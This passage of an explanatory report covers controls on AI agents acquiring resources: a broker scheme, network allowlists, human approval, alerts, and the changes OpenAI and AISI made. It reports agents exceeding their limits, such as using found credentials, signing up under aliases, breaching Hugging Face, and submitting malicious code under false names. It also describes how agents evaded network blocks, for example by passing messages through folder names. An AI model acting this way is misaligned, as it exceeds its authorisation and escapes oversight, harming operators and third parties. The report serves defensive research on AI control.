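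| Quarantine | Stores whatever the provider returns where the agent can't use it | The computer exists, but the agent can't log in |
| Resolve | Finds out from the provider what the resource can actually do | The login has administrator rights and access to outside networks |
| Activate | Decides whether the agent may use the resource, given everything else it holds | The broker refuses |

If the broker approves a resource, the agent receives a reference to it that works only through the broker. The broker checks again at each use, so approval of one action doesn't authorize a different action or remain valid after the policy changes. A delivery that arrives after its order has timed out goes into quarantine like any other.

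Zhu and Wang prove that no check based only on the order and payment could replace the last two steps. Suppose two computers have the same price, description and receipt, but one comes with a limited login and the other with an administrator's. A program that examines only the paperwork has to treat them alike, so it will either allow the dangerous computer or block the harmless one. To do better, it has to inspect the delivery or have a reliable guarantee from the provider about the most the resource could do.

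Large cloud companies already make part of this distinction. Amazon's cloud requires one permission to start a server and another to attach a particular set of access rights to it, and Google's has a similar rule. Zhu and Wang want operators to have one policy that they can apply across many providers and that also covers things other than servers, including free accounts and new agents.

In the second example, an operator permits one active worker, but the agent signs up under four aliases to get four free workers. All four would fit within a budget of any size because they cost nothing. The broker instead traces the aliases to the same controller and activates only one worker. Issuing the agent a new authorization doesn't reset the count.

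The broker can also enforce rules about combinations of permissions. An operator might let an agent either read sensitive data or publish to the internet, but not both. A broker that checked each permission separately would approve both, because each is acceptable alone.

In the third example, the agent gets a refund for a credential that still works. If the agent then buys another, it has two working credentials and has paid for one. A policy that allows one active credential should prohibit this, but a budget that only adds the refund back would permit it. Under the scheme, the refund restores the money, but the first credential counts toward the limit until the provider confirms that nobody can use it, even if the agent reports having deleted it.

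### How well the scheme works

Zhu and Wang tested a program that implements the scheme on 60 constructed cases, with four harmless and eight unsafe cases for each of five kinds of resource: paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and helper agents. The program accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It rejected 25 at activation, five at delivery and ten at the moment of use, after the circumstances or the requested action had changed. A separately written checking program reached the same decision in every case and detected all 89 attempts to tamper with the records.

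Six simpler checks, such as one that looked only at the price, accepted all 60 cases. This result doesn't show how often real payment or login systems fail, because Zhu and Wang designed every case to pass the simpler checks.

A further test used parts of two real coding agents, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, with a broker that controlled isolated programs on one computer. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a program without authorization. The requests came from a script rather than an AI model pursuing a goal, and the test involved no outside provider.

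The perfect scores show that the program does what its designers intended. They are weak evidence of how it would handle attacks the designers did not consider, since the 40 unsafe cases are eight kinds of attack applied to five kinds of resource.

The paper also proves eight safety properties, which cover far more situations than any set of tests could. But the proofs depend on 11 assumptions, including that nobody can break the broker. The most demanding assumption is that the agent acquires resources, and later uses them, only through the broker. The setup that Zhu and Wang tested therefore excludes direct network access and general use of the command line, which many coding agents depend on. In the July incidents, agents found credentials in public places and used them directly. This scheme would not have stopped them unless the operators had also blocked every way around the broker.

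The scheme adds little computing time, with a median of about two milliseconds on an Apple M4 Max chip, excluding storage, network delays and the provider's own work. Getting the information that the broker needs takes more work. Zhu and Wang examined 32 published items, mostly technical specifications for agents and payments, for 39 facts relevant to activation. Of the 1,248 possible entries, 1,230 were missing. An operator would have to write software to get those facts from each provider, and when a provider can't supply them, the agent may have paid for something it isn't allowed to use. The safety proofs don't show that agents can still get work done under the scheme, because a broker that refused every request would satisfy them all. The evidence that agents can do so comes from a small number of harmless test cases.

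### Approved network destinations

An operator can list the sites and services that an agent may contact and block everything else. This makes many of the credentials an agent might come across useless to it. For example, a login to a stranger's storage account doesn't provide any storage if the agent can't connect to the service.

The remaining risk comes from the approved destinations. After agents took over OpenAI's package service, OpenAI restricted the requests they could send to it. Within days, agents were passing messages through folder names instead of file contents, and they soon found another flaw that let them reach the internet. An approved site may also have several uses. AISI's agents had a good reason to download tools from the internet, but Mythos 5 opened accounts under false names and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a common source of tools.

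Blocking a destination can also make a task impossible, which gives the agent a reason to try to get around the block. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's agents had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files in Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. After reasoning about the problem at length, it attacked the package service to try to reach the internet. Four days later, another agent couldn't download a protein database it needed, so it wrote the first post on what became the message board, a note in the package service asking other agents to upload the file.

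Something similar happened at AISI, where faulty instructions in some runs led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within its intended scope. Agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had the information they needed, so the faulty instructions are only part of the explanation. AISI now plans to check that each task can be solved by the intended route. In tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, giving agents an approved way to report being stuck sharply reduced violations, so operators who block a route may get better results if they also give agents a way to ask for help.

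### Human approval

An operator can require a person to approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends this for connecting to outside networks, resetting systems and deleting important records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this itself could avoid the check.

People approve requests less carefully when they receive too many. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack in which criminals send an employee repeated login prompts until the employee accepts one. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, somebody spends 50 minutes a day reviewing them and probably gives the last ones little scrutiny. Frequent requests also give an agent more chances to ask the user for a password.

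A person can instead approve a whole plan in advance, or a second model can review risky actions. OpenAI sells such a review feature with Codex, and in preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run that OpenAI tested. But an agent may need only one successful action to obtain a powerful credential. The reviewer may also share the agent's weaknesses, as Seymour Cash did with Claudius.

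### Alerts on new accounts and unusual bills

Alerts can shorten the time that an agent or thief has to benefit from a conversion, although they don't block it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends recording every change to identities and permissions, and regularly comparing the register of approved agents with the agents running. Agents should not be able to edit these logs.

In late June, an agent at OpenAI used an administrator's credential to create a permanent account in the package service. Staff didn't find the account until July 5. An alert for new accounts might have exposed the problem earlier.

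Such alerts cover only the operator's own systems, so OpenAI would not receive one if an agent opened an account with another company. Billing alerts arrive after the money is spent. They work well against mining, which runs up a large bill for a small return, but badly against a single purchase that gives the agent something powerful for a few dollars. They don't detect the use of free resources.

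The main burden of running a monitor is investigating false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a monitor that checks 100,000 runs a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand would raise 100 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, investigating them would take staff 50 hours a day. If staff dismiss alerts quickly to keep up, they will probably dismiss some real ones.

### What OpenAI and AISI changed

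OpenAI's first fixes were too narrow. In early July it stopped giving new research workloads the shared credential and blocked the parts of the package service with known flaws, but agents reached the internet again within days. After learning of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused research-cluster runs of its most advanced models if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then decided case by case which work could resume. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model responsible for most of the activity.

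OpenAI assumes that agents will sometimes break through one layer of protection, so it now requires high-risk workloads to run in stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network control. These workloads can't connect to the internet directly or through another system, though some can use a service that supplies stored copies of web content. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them. Much of this work was unfinished when OpenAI described it in August.

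OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. Its monitoring software examines models' written reasoning and actions and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

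That estimate is probably too favorable to the system, since OpenAI made it after learning what the agents had done. The rule about pausing may matter more than faster detection. Under the new rule, staff who received an alert like the one on June 27 would need a reason to continue the test instead of a reason to stop it. An hour is fairly quick compared with the nearly 13 hours the agents took to gain administrator access at Hugging Face, but far too slow to stop an online purchase.

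AISI described similar changes, which were also under way at the time of publication. It is adding detailed network controls, which it already used in all its other evaluations, to its simulated networks for cybersecurity tests. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be standard in these tests. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test, and it is searching its past evaluations for similar behavior. Restricting internet access makes the tests less realistic, because a human attacker would have full access, but AISI hopes to preserve as much realism as it can.

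### The cost to research

OpenAI wrote in July that its strict new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and in August it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of other workloads remained paused until staff could move them to the new environments.

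Some of these costs are temporary. Moving old workloads to safer systems is mostly a one-time job, and by late 2026 OpenAI was selling Astra, the model family that had prompted some of the strictest rules. Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers, or about $20 for every $100 of use, though the share varies considerably between workloads.

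The two-week pause and the 20% overhead are specific enough to suggest that the disruption was substantial, although OpenAI has an interest in showing that it made sacrifices for safety and hasn't given a total for the delays. The disruption also affected safety research, because studying how a model misbehaves often requires running it with tools. OpenAI said that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.
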